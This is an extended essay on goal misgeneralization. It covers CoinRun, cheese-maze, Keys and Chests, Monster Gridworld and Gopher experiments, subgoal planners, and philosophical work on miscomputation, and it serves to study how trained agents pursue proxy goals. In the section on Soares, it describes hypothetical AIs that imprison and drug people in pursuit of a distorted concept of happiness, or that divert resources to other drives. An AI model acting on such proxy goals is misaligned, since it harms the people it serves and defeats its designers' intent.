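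## Can an agent have the wrong goal if it cannot represent the right one?

An agent that can't tell a line from any other yellow thing can't reject lines in favour of gems. It seems odd to say that such an agent has the wrong goal, and whether it does depends on which of the two definitions of goal misgeneralization we use.

A hypothetical CoinRun agent runs, jumps and avoids monsters well but has no usable representation of the coin. Its network responds the same way to a ledge with a coin and to a bare ledge. When the designers move the coin to the middle of the level, the agent runs past it to the end wall.

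Langosco and colleagues can call this a wrong goal. Armstrong and colleagues write out the definition in symbols. Let R be the reward that the designers used in training, R′ some other reward, π the agent's policy, and best(R) a policy that earns as much of R as possible. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if there is some R′ for which

- π ≈ best(R′) ≈ best(R) on the training levels, and
- π ≈ best(R′), but π is not close to best(R), on the new levels.

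If R′ is a reward for reaching the end, the coin-blind agent meets both conditions. The conditions concern only what the agent does, so it doesn't matter whether its network could have detected a coin.

Under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, the same run is a capability failure. The coin-blind agent reaches the end as skilfully as an agent that detects coins and ignores them, and any damage from reaching the end would be the same, which supports calling the run a goal failure. But repairing the coin-blind agent would require teaching it to detect coins as well as to go for them, which supports the stricter definition.

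### What counts as quick tuning

Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task is quick relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a better prompt for a language model or training a network further on a small amount of data.

Shah and colleagues apply the test to a toy example where we can see exactly what the system represents. An assistant books flights for Alice by scoring each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether any of it is at night. It infers each feature's weight from her past choices. Her own weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flying, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit her past choices equally well. An assistant that learns the second set gives higher scores to expensive night flights, and from a new list it books the flight she would like least.

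Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because they count changing the three weights as quick tuning, and the right weights would lead to the right booking. They say the assistant is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it would need a feature it lacks. If Alice had wanted that trip all along, the assistant might book the same flight by the same calculation, but its failure would be one of capability. Yet a programmer could probably add the missing feature in a few minutes, and if that counts as quick tuning, the failure is one of goal again. Shah and colleagues call the choice of what tuning to allow "a thorny question", and they settled it with a simple assumption for the sake of the example.

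With a neural network, we have to choose how much further training an agent can need and still count as capable of pursuing a goal. Suppose an untrained agent needs 200 million steps on levels with randomly placed coins to learn to get them reliably. The coin-blind agent needs 30 million further steps, because it must learn to detect coins. An indifferent agent, whose network detects coins but whose actions don't depend on them, needs 1 million.

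| Agent | Extra training needed | Share of training from scratch | Verdict if "quickly" means under 20% | Verdict if "quickly" means under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-blind | 30 million steps | 15% | Goal failure | Capability failure |
| Indifferent | 1 million steps | 0.5% | Goal failure | Goal failure |

With a limit of 0.1%, the indifferent agent would also count as incapable. The coin-blind agent passes the looser test only because it can already run and jump, which saves it most of the 200 million steps. It would be better to compare the CoinRun agent with one that moves equally well but has never encountered a coin. If the CoinRun agent learned to fetch coins no faster than that one, it had learned nothing useful about coins in training. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues report such a comparison. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained would meet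 all of these limits, if getting fewer than three coins in four counts as doing the task well.

An agent may also learn slowly for reasons unrelated to ability. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then, for another 3 million steps, a different one. The agents kept valuing features of the first object even when the second lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. An agent that already values the end of the level might therefore be slow to learn to pursue coins because its old goal interferes, even if it detects coins perfectly. The result of the tuning test can thus depend on an agent's goals as well as its ability, although the test was meant to measure ability separately.

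Shah and colleagues also apply their definition to failures that others had found, without tuning any of the systems. Apart from CoinRun, these were image classifiers. One was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Another relied on which hospital an X-ray came from when it predicted pneumonia. A third, trained on images that showed wolves only in snow, called any animal in snow a wolf. In each case, Shah and colleagues list the retained capability as "image feature detection". A network that detects rulers has that capability, but it may be far from able to detect tumours, as the intended goal requires.

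The hardest of Shah and colleagues' cases to count as a goal failure is a classifier meant to recognise criminals from their faces, a kind of research they do not endorse. Critics suspect it had learned to tell frowns from smiles. If faces carry no information about who is a criminal, no amount of tuning could give the classifier the intended ability, so this would be a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

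### A network that tracks the cheese and goes elsewhere

The opposite case is an agent that does represent its intended target. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks inside one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

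Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 runs in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner because the routes to them diverged at some square. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these runs. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance between the cheese and the square where the routes diverged helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, and that the agent has several goals whose influence depends on the maze.

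About halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers it computes from the current picture) form 128 grids of 16 by 16. The researchers picked out by eye 11 grids with high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these grids, they replaced the values with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The grids therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

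The researchers then changed a single number out of 32,768, giving one square of one grid a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The agent was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese was more effective than any edit, so other parts of the network must also help the agent find cheese.

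This agent fails in the same way under both definitions. It often gets the cheese without any tuning, so it has the capability that Shah and colleagues require. On the runs where it goes to the corner instead, it competently reaches the wrong place. The network represents the cheese's position and uses it, yet the agent may still pass the cheese by. An agent that can represent the right target therefore may not pursue it.

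The agent responds mainly to nearby cheese, and the swapped grids give some evidence that this is not due to short-sightedness, which would be a defect of perception. In one illustration, the researchers inserted values from a maze with the cheese far from the corner. The agent ignored that position, as it tends to ignore real cheese there, so the later layers did not act on the signal even though it was present.

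Another experiment separates perceiving a goal from pursuing it less clearly. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between a network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted it from the activations while the agent was running. The agent went for the cheese much less often. They describe this as weakening its pursuit of cheese, but also say it often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. Adding the difference, a simple way to try to strengthen the right goal, did not make the agent seek cheese more.

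### A wrong concept or a mixture of drives

The maze agent seems to have had at least two goals at once. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that safety researchers were confusing two ways an AI can go wrong after behaving well in training. In his examples of both, the AI tells people jokes, buys them flowers and listens to their troubles, so it seems to be trying to make them happy.

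In one story, the AI pursues something like happiness, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong. Once it is powerful enough, it locks each person in a separate cell and fills them with opiates. In the other story, the AI never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of drives, such as desires for energy and memory, that happened to balance in training so that it pleased people. When its circumstances and abilities change, the balance shifts, and it spends most of its resources on things that have little to do with happiness.

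Soares thinks the remedies differ, because the AI with the faulty concept needs a concept that matches ours in extreme cases, while the AI with the mixture has to be made to care about one thing in the first place. He also thinks "misgeneralization" fits the mixture especially badly. Primates evolved under selection for passing on their genes, but those that invented condoms weren't misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they had never been guided by one.

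Several people replied that the distinction is a matter of degree. One argued that the AI got the wrong goal in both stories, and that whether a goal counts as a single clean concept or many fragments depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Goodman made the same point about "green" and "grue". Another said that both AIs pursue something that was only correlated with happiness in training.

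Brown and Young's work supports this reply. They model an agent's preferences with a few numbers that change during training, and the same kind of model covers an agent that has learned one object or two in succession. An agent with a single goal would then be the limiting case in which one feature outweighs the rest. But differences of degree can still matter for how to fix an agent. In the maze agent, correcting what counts as cheese would not change its tendency to go to the corner.

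Langosco drew the line differently. He said that if the designers reward an AI for making people happy and it does so with opiates, it is doing well on the training objective, so the designers specified the wrong objective. He would call only the mixture goal misgeneralization. Another commenter noted that this depends on whether a drugged prisoner counts as happy, so here too the verdict depends on the task description.

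Soares mainly worried that people would treat the whole problem as a lack of skill that greater intelligence will fix. He agreed that a very capable AI would probably know what people mean by happiness, but thought that knowing this wouldn't make the AI care about it. The maze agent is a modest example of this gap between knowing and caring. Others have pointed out that language models differ from early primates because they learn human concepts from vast amounts of text before anyone trains them to act. The right concept is then at least available as a goal, which may make that goal easier to instil.

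### Which kind of representation matters

These arguments use "represent" in different senses. The 11 grids detect cheese, in that their values depend on where it is and the agent's moves depend on those values. Soares means something richer, a concept that an AI could apply to unfamiliar cases and compare with what people mean, and nobody has shown that the maze network has one. Shah and colleagues require neither, since they allow a model to count as capable if it could soon acquire what it lacks. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning. A grid of numbers that peaks at the cheese has a clear form, but as with the frog, one can still ask whether it means cheese or just a patch of a certain colour.

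Even Langosco and colleagues' definition requires some representation of the coin. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that was perfectly competent at reaching the end would have to detect coins in order to avoid any in its path. The coin-blind agent would run into some coins, ending those levels before it reached the wall, so it only approximately satisfies the condition π ≈ best(R′).

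A proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent with a correct model of its environment can still have the wrong goal. Suppose the intended goal and another goal have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some new situation every policy that is best for the other goal does very badly at the intended one. An agent that has a correct model of its environment and competently pursues the other goal everywhere will also do as well as possible at the intended goal in training. A training process that may produce any competent agent with the best results may therefore produce this one, which will fail at the intended goal in the new situation. The proof does not show how often this happens.

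### Agents that consider several goals

If training leaves the goal open, an agent could take several candidate goals into account. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun by training a "prudent" agent, without human advice, to maximise the average of two guesses about the reward, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, a rate between those of the standard agent and an agent whose reward a person had picked.

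Shah and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a system keeps every function that fits its training and defers to people when those functions disagree. They warn that the system may be too cautious if it acts only when all the functions agree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a training method that relies on a trustworthy reward in the levels that distinguish two goals. They propose that later methods treat the true goal as uncertain in those levels.

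A commenter on the CoinRun work thought that any AI capable of doing science, on finding a coin in the middle of a level, would notice that its past rewards fit two hypotheses, give them roughly equal odds, and then run a test or ask someone, all without being prompted. To do this, the AI would have to be able to represent both hypotheses, which the coin-blind agent cannot do. It would also have to care which one its designers meant. An AI that had come to value reaching the end of the level for its own sake could work out that the designers wanted the coin and still have no reason to turn back.

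## Is pursuing a useless intermediate step a wrong goal or bad planning?

An agent can care about what its designers rewarded and still waste effort on the way to it. An intermediate step that an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal is called an instrumental subgoal. For most people, money is one. Suppose two men go on saving long after they have enough to live on. One is a miser, who likes having money. The other wants a secure old age but overestimates what it will cost. Their bank statements may look the same, although the miser has an odd goal and the other man has a poor plan.

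Trained agents also keep taking intermediate steps that no longer help. This can be read as a wrong goal, where the agent has come to value the step for its own sake, or as bad planning, where it values only the final goal but misjudges when the step helps.

### Surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues produced this kind of failure in a game they call Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It collects each key it reaches, and the game displays its inventory in the top right corner of the picture. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and one key disappears. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

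In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half of them could be useful. Sometimes it headed for the keys in the inventory display, which it already had, and spent the rest of the episode trying to pick them up while chests remained closed.

With four keys and eight chests, every key could open a chest, so training never gave the agent a reason to leave a key alone. However, collecting keys was a weaker proxy for reward than reaching the end of the level was in CoinRun, because an agent that collected keys and never went to a chest would have earned nothing. The agent must therefore have learned something about chests too.

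Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which attributes its behavior to a wrong goal. They suggest that it may have learned this because agents pick up keys more often than they open chests. An agent needs a key to open a chest, so early in training it will pick up keys at least as often as it opens chests.

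In a comment on Koch and Langosco's early account of the experiments, Adam Shimi suggested that the agent might instead have learned to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". He asked whether it went on to open the chests when it wasn't stuck trying to reach its inventory, but nobody replied in that discussion. On this description, the agent's plan ends with every chest open, which is what the designers wanted. The plan worked well in training and is only slow in the test.

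The training algorithm discounted rewards by only 0.1% per step of delay, so a 100-step detour to fetch useless keys would reduce the value of the chests opened afterwards by about 10% (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Even if the training levels had contained surplus keys, the agent would have had only a mild incentive to ignore them.

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent earned much less reward in the test than in training, which seems to count against Shimi's description. But some of the drop could come from the difference between the levels, because the number of keys limits how many chests an agent can open in training, while the number of chests limits it in the test.

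Shimi's question would help settle whether the agent still pursues chests, but an agent that valued both keys and chests would also open the chests in the end. A better test would keep the number of keys the same and vary the number of closed chests. An agent that wants keys only for opening chests should make shorter detours for them as the chests run out, and none once it holds a key for every remaining chest. If the agent goes just as far for a key in a maze with no chests, it is better described as having the wrong goal. If its detours get shorter but it still collects a few keys too many, it is better described as planning badly, because it treats keys as a means and miscounts how many it needs.

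An observer could explain any result as bad planning by supposing that the agent believes in a hidden chest, much as one can pair any reward with a planner that produces the observed behavior. That belief would be worth attributing to the agent only if it helped predict something else the agent does.

The inventory episodes are hard to explain on either reading. An agent that wants keys already has the ones shown in the inventory, so even the goal reading requires the agent to mistake a picture of a key for a key in the maze. The planning reading requires that mistake and a second one, because the agent was holding a key while a chest was still closed, so it had everything it needed to earn more reward.

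### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Monster Gridworld, a game on a 14 by 14 grid. Each episode starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster reaches it while it has no shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none.

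They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25 steps had little experience of a grid without them. During the test, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random.

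In this case, only the game's length changed between training and test. The agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by defeating the monsters.

On the goal reading, the agent values shields as well as apples, and Shah and colleagues list its misgeneralized goal as "collect apples and shields". Apples earned it points and shields never did, so its training contained the information needed to distinguish them. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in 25 steps. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present, and place the agent somewhere in the middle.

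On the planning reading, the agent wants apples and wants to avoid being hit, but overestimates how much protection it needs. It receives the whole grid as input, so it can see that the monsters have gone, but it may act as if they could come back, and its short episodes gave it little chance to learn otherwise. Its place in the middle of the spectrum also fits this reading, since an overcautious agent would still spend some of its time on apples. Longer training doesn't favour either reading, because it could have taught the agent that shields aren't worth having or that destroyed monsters don't return.

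The agent can hold at most ten shields, which suggests a test. An agent collecting shields for protection has no use for an eleventh, whatever it expects the monsters to do. If the agent keeps heading for shields while holding ten, that favours the goal reading. The evidence would be imperfect, because an agent trained on 25-step episodes may rarely have held ten shields, and its network may never have learned to respond to a full inventory.

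The two readings may also be closer than the miser and the worrier suggest. Langosco and colleagues mention earlier work which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained to pursue a proxy. An agent that can't plan far ahead may protect itself better if shields simply attract it than if it has to work out each time what a shield is for. As long as there are monsters, the attraction serves the same purpose as a plan. Saying that the agent values shields describes the attraction, while saying that it misjudges the danger describes the purpose the attraction served in training. The first description is more useful for predicting what the agent will do in an empty grid, because the second doesn't specify when the misjudgement will occur.

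### Asking for the value of 6

Language models can also learn to take useless steps from a few examples, without any change to their weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a description of a computer that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. In the description, the computer asks for the value of any unknown variable and gives the answer when all the values are known. Ten sample dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns.

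Gopher then behaved correctly on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked a redundant question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied 6, it answered 8. The instructions mentioned "zero or more" unknown variables, but none of the examples had zero.

Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. On the planning reading, Gopher was trying to evaluate the expression and wrongly judged that it needed more information. A third possibility is that Gopher, which was trained to predict text, continued the dialogue in the format of the examples, where a question always followed the expression. In that case, it neither valued the question nor thought it useful.

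The published dialogues give some evidence against the planning reading. If Gopher had mistaken numerals for unknowns, it should have asked about the 2 as well as the 6. In all three of the sample dialogues without unknowns, it asked about one number and then gave the right answer. That fits a rule of asking at least once better than it fits a mistake about what is unknown.

Changing the user's reply could provide a stronger test. In those three dialogues, the user always repeated the number Gopher asked about, so we can't tell whether Gopher used the reply. If the user answered "7" to "What's 6?", a model that needed the value would give 9 as the answer to 6 + 2, while a model that asked only because it always asks would probably still give 8. Gopher might also take the 7 as a correction from the user, so the test would need many expressions and different wordings.

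The useless question is easy to tell apart from an ordinary mistake. When Gopher had to evaluate 6 + u, it correctly asked for the value of u, but after the user said it was −4, Gopher got the sum wrong and answered −4 instead of 2.

### When one part sets the subgoals

So far, we have had to infer which steps an agent values from its behaviour, but some agents have one part that proposes subgoals and another that carries them out. In an agent called LEAP, a planner searches for a short sequence of subgoals leading to the final goal, and a policy takes the first subgoal as input and acts to reach it. An agent called Skipper instead treats several proposed states as points on a map, estimates the routes between them, and picks the next one to head for.

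Such an agent can fail because the upper part chooses a bad subgoal. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, illustrate this with a grid game in which the agent must find a sword and a shield before it approaches a monster. In one example, an agent that already holds both items plans to reach the monster by first reaching a state in which it holds neither. This is impossible because the agent can't drop an item once it has picked it up.

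Suppose the lower part does its best to reach that situation. Judged as a whole, the agent has the right goal, defeating the monster, but has planned badly. The lower part has made no mistake about its goal, since it is pursuing exactly the one it received. Similarly, if a dispatcher sends a courier to the wrong address, the company has made a planning error and the courier has done his job correctly. But someone who judged the courier by where the parcel should have gone would conclude that he had competently pursued the wrong goal.

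These verdicts are compatible because they concern different things, and the engineers can check each one. They can read the subgoal directly from the program, which they can't do with the Keys and Chests agent because it uses a single network to turn pictures into actions.

A layered agent also lets us identify what is wrong with a subgoal. Zhao and colleagues value a subgoal by adding the reward the agent collects on the way to the value of the place where it ends up, discounted for the time taken. The upper part can therefore go wrong by assuming that the agent will arrive when it won't, or by overestimating what it can gain after it arrives. The impossible situation without sword and shield is an example of the first error. A surplus key would be an example of the second, since the agent can reach the key but gains nothing from it.

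### Judging which targets are within reach

Zhao and colleagues address the error about whether a subgoal can be reached. They call the proposed subgoals targets, and note that many planning agents treat any target their own model can generate as reachable. Some generated targets could never occur in the game, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. Others are possible in the game but unreachable from the agent's current situation, such as one in which it hasn't yet found the sword it is carrying.

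To fix this, they add a network, the evaluator, that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target. After each move, the evaluator adjusts its estimate towards one more than its estimate from the new position. The count is zero once the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the episode ends first. If the agent can never reach a target, the estimates for it keep rising, and the agent learns to reject it.

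This works only if the evaluator's training includes unreachable targets. Agents commonly learn about targets by looking back over an episode and treating a place they happened to reach as if they had been aiming for it. Every such target was reachable at some point in that episode, so the agent gets little practice at recognising an impossible one, just as the Keys and Chests agent never had the chance to learn that a key could be useless. Zhao and colleagues therefore added targets from other episodes and targets generated by the agent's own model.

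*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mingde Zhao's 2025 doctoral thesis, reports the results in more detail. On the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the targets that Skipper's model proposed could never occur, and about 5% were real situations that the agent could not reach from its current position. With the evaluator, Skipper chose such targets much less often and succeeded more often on new levels. LEAP also improved, but it is more fragile than Skipper because one impossible subgoal spoils its whole sequence. It failed so often on the larger grids that Zhao presented its results on smaller ones.

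In the same chapter, Zhao takes capability to mean how competently an agent carries out its targets, and the goal side to mean whether those targets are valid. He argues that the evaluator reduces both kinds of misgeneralization, because one false judgement about reachability can count as either. The agent has misjudged its own abilities and so pursues a target it should have rejected.

Zhao goes further and describes all goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, as a form of delusional planning. This description suits agents such as LEAP, which have a final goal separate from their targets, so a target can be a mistaken means to that goal. It suits the CoinRun agent less well, because nothing in that agent's design proposes targets or represents a final goal.

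The argument also changes what counts as a bad target. Most of Zhao's bad targets are impossible to reach, and his thesis says the resulting behaviour is often erratic. Someone who saw only the erratic movements would probably report a loss of ability, even though the program has an explicit, mistaken target. In his experiments, Zhao counted impossible targets and successes on new levels but did not sort the failures into goal failures and capability failures. His claim that better judgement reduces both therefore rests on the argument, not on a measurement.

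The evaluator wouldn't have helped with the surplus keys, because the agent could reach all of them. To reject a useless key, a layered agent would need an accurate estimate of what having the key leads to. Such agents usually learn this estimate as a single number, the expected future reward. If that number is too high for a key that opens nothing, there is no way to tell from it alone whether the agent expects another chest or has come to value the key for its own sake.

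## Do different levels of analysis give different verdicts?

When an agent's behaviour doesn't settle what goal it was pursuing, researchers can look inside its network. What they find may support a different verdict from the one its behaviour suggests, so it helps to know which question each finding answers. The neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982) offers a standard way to sort these questions. Marr argued that fully understanding a machine that processes information requires explaining it at three levels, and he used a cash register as his example.

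### The cash register

Marr's computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, which suits a shop because addition matches what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer pays for them in two piles. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine represents numbers and how it adds them. A register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first, and carry. The level of implementation covers the hardware, such as toothed wheels or electronic circuits. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with different hardware.

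If a worn tooth stops a wheel from carrying, the register will give 2 as the sum of 7 and 5. The hardware is damaged, the procedure lacks a step, and the machine no longer adds, so something is wrong at every level. Suppose instead that the shop introduces a three-for-two offer on goods that cost 4 each. The register charges 12 for three of them when the customer owes 8. Its wheels and procedure work and its sum is correct, but adding is no longer the right thing to compute. The CoinRun agent resembles the register in the second case, because its weights were frozen and only the game changed.

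Dennett's intentional stance is one of three strategies for predicting behavior that people often match to Marr's levels. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the set time. Someone who takes the intentional stance also assumes that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett compared this stance to Marr's computational level. But a full explanation in Marr's sense needs all three levels, whereas an observer can choose whichever of Dennett's stances predicts well enough with the least effort. A cash register also has a computational level, though it doesn't help to attribute desires to it.

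Dennett's scheme suggests a way to sort failures. The intentional stance works only while a system acts sensibly, so when the system stops doing so, the observer falls back on the design or physical stance. An observer could then call a failure a goal failure if the intentional stance still predicts the agent's behavior, and a capability failure if it doesn't.

Langosco and colleagues turned much the same idea into a calculation and tried it on several kinds of scripted run in a 20-by-20 grid. In one kind, the walker takes the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be, although the goal has moved. In another, the walker has memorised a single path but starts away from it, and moves at random unless it comes across that path. They compared how probable each run would be if the walker were heading for some particular square with how probable it would be if the walker were a simple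 device that responds only to the kind of cell in front of it. The walker that went to the old square had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent with a goal, and the lost walker had a probability of 0.0674.

The calculation separates the two failures well in this small world using only behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance how likely each possible goal is.

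### What the two halves of the agent learned

Their CoinRun agent has one network with two outputs. The actor chooses the next move, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Both use the same layers to process the picture. During training, the algorithm uses the critic's estimates to determine whether a move turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, the actor's choices no longer depend on the critic's estimates.

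Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels and found that its value estimate was highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They also measured how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, but they treated this as weak evidence because the direction of the influence was often hard to interpret, with deadly buzzsaws sometimes seeming to raise the estimate, and because the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

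The two outputs conflicted when the end wall was permeable. An agent that pursued what its critic rated highest would have stopped just before the wall or come back to it, but the actor ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned to value the wall and the actor learned to move right, and they call the actor's target a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

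On this account, one agent has two wrong goals. But the critic may not have a goal, because its output is a forecast of reward. Only the coin brings reward in this game, so a high estimate at a wall with no coin is a false prediction. If we describe the critic in terms of belief and desire at all, it seems to have a false belief about where reward comes from, which is closer to a lack of ability than to a wrong goal. The actor's habit of moving right is the better candidate for the agent's goal, since it drives the agent through the level.

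Langosco and colleagues also point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation, because the actor is separate and might have learned something else.

### The coin feature

Separate evidence on how such a network detects coins comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), in which Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a CoinRun network they had trained for about 2 billion steps. The network has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for small patterns. In the third, the researchers grouped outputs that tended to be high together into a few features, then looked at the image patches that activated each feature most. One feature responded to coins, and others to buzzsaws, walls or the ends of platforms.

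Koch and Langosco applied the same tools to that network on levels with randomly placed coins. No feature now picked out coins in every setting. Several responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. They called the results "somewhat inconclusive", but thought how the network detected coins depended on their surroundings. If so, the agent may have run past the moved coin partly because it failed to detect it, which would be a capability failure.

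An incident in the original study supports the same conclusion. The critic's estimate of the agent's chance of finishing rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, as coins always were.

Hilton gave several reasons for caution about Koch and Langosco's analysis. His network had learned on the original version of CoinRun, while the test levels came from a later version that looks slightly different, so the images were more unfamiliar to the network than the researchers may have realised. They had also used the modified levels both to choose the most important features and to measure how much each one mattered, so they might have missed a coin feature with a weaker influence. Lastly, the method displays only the patches that raise a feature most, so coins can fill the display even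 if they contribute little to the feature.

Hilton also gave two possible reasons why coins might affect the critic less once they moved. The early layers might respond less to a coin in a new place, or the later layers might give the response less weight. These correspond roughly to failing to detect the coin and detecting it without valuing it. He thought both were probably happening, and suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their influence in the modified levels.

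Even if its coin feature is broken, the network may still be able to detect coins. Hilton and colleagues edited their network's weights to stop it from using its buzzsaw feature, and the share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, the share rose to 32.20%. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and the same may be true of coins.

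The evidence in the table comes from more than one agent. The feature results come from Hilton's network, and the critic and wall results come from agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, but both kinds of agent ignore the moved coin.

| What researchers examined | What they found | Verdict it suggests | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent runs past the coin to the end | Wrong goal | An agent that couldn't detect the coin would do the same |
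| Features | None picks out coins in every setting once the coin has moved | Failed detection | The method may have missed a coin feature, and there may be other ways to detect coins |
| Critic | Its estimate peaks at the end wall, with or without a coin | Valuing the wall, or a false forecast | The actor doesn't consult it |
| Actor | It runs through the permeable wall | Moving right for its own sake | Training never included anything beyond the wall |

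The verdicts of wrong goal and failed detection may have a common cause. Hilton and colleagues proposed that a network forms clear features for things that vary during training, though they called this idea "highly unproven". In training, the layout of the levels varied, but the coin was always at the end. The network could therefore do well in training without a feature that detected coins anywhere in a level, and without the actor learning to go wherever the coin was.

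### Computing badly or computing something else

Philosophers of computing have debated a simpler version of the question. An AND gate is an electronic part that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose its sensitivity to voltage drifts until it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is what an OR gate does. It might now be computing AND badly or computing OR correctly.

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classified errors by the stage at which they enter, from the original idea for a machine to its running hardware. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, summarise the categories. A mistake is a conceptual error, as when a designer misunderstands what the client wants. A failure is an error in writing down the requirements or turning them into an algorithm, and a slip is an error in the code.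 An operational malfunction is a hardware fault while the machine is running, as the drifting gate would be.

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that the gate computes OR without error. He holds that computing is following a rule, and that a gate can follow only the rule built into its physical structure, because it has no access to its designer's intentions. The drift may be a hardware malfunction, but the computation is correct. In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, an earlier reply to Fresco and Primiero, Dewhurst had argued only that somebody else's error, such as a programmer's, can't make a machine in good physical order miscompute. He later extended the argument to machines with damaged hardware.

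Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, agrees that what a device computes depends only on its internal organisation, but argues that what it ought to compute depends on things outside it, such as its designer's intentions or its role in a larger system. A device miscomputes when the two differ, so the drifted gate computes OR and also miscomputes. If two people intend the same device to compute different functions, it may miscompute by one person's standard but not the other's.

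Dewhurst accepts that a mismatch of this kind explains what people usually call miscomputation, so his disagreement with Tucker is partly about the word "miscomputation". Neither thinks the gate's present workings alone make its output wrong.

Fresco and Shagrir show in *The Challenge of Miscomputation* why it is hard to build a standard of correctness into the definition of computing. If a device must follow the norm of computing one particular function to count as computing, then a device that deviates isn't computing at all. If the norm is just to compute some function or other, a deviating device still meets it and makes no error. In the same way, an agent always succeeds if we infer its goal from everything it does. When a reader asked how miscomputation differed from Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus, Piccinini replied in *The Importance of Miscomputation* that Kripke was writing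 about people who follow rules, but that the connection was worth exploring.

Moving the coin doesn't change the function that the CoinRun network computes from each picture. By Dewhurst's standard, the network makes no error on the new levels, and any fault lies with the people who chose the training levels. He draws on an example from the philosopher Justin Garson, in which a child becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home and is later diagnosed with conduct disorder in a safer one. Garson would call this a mismatch between a working system and a new environment, which also describes distribution shift well.

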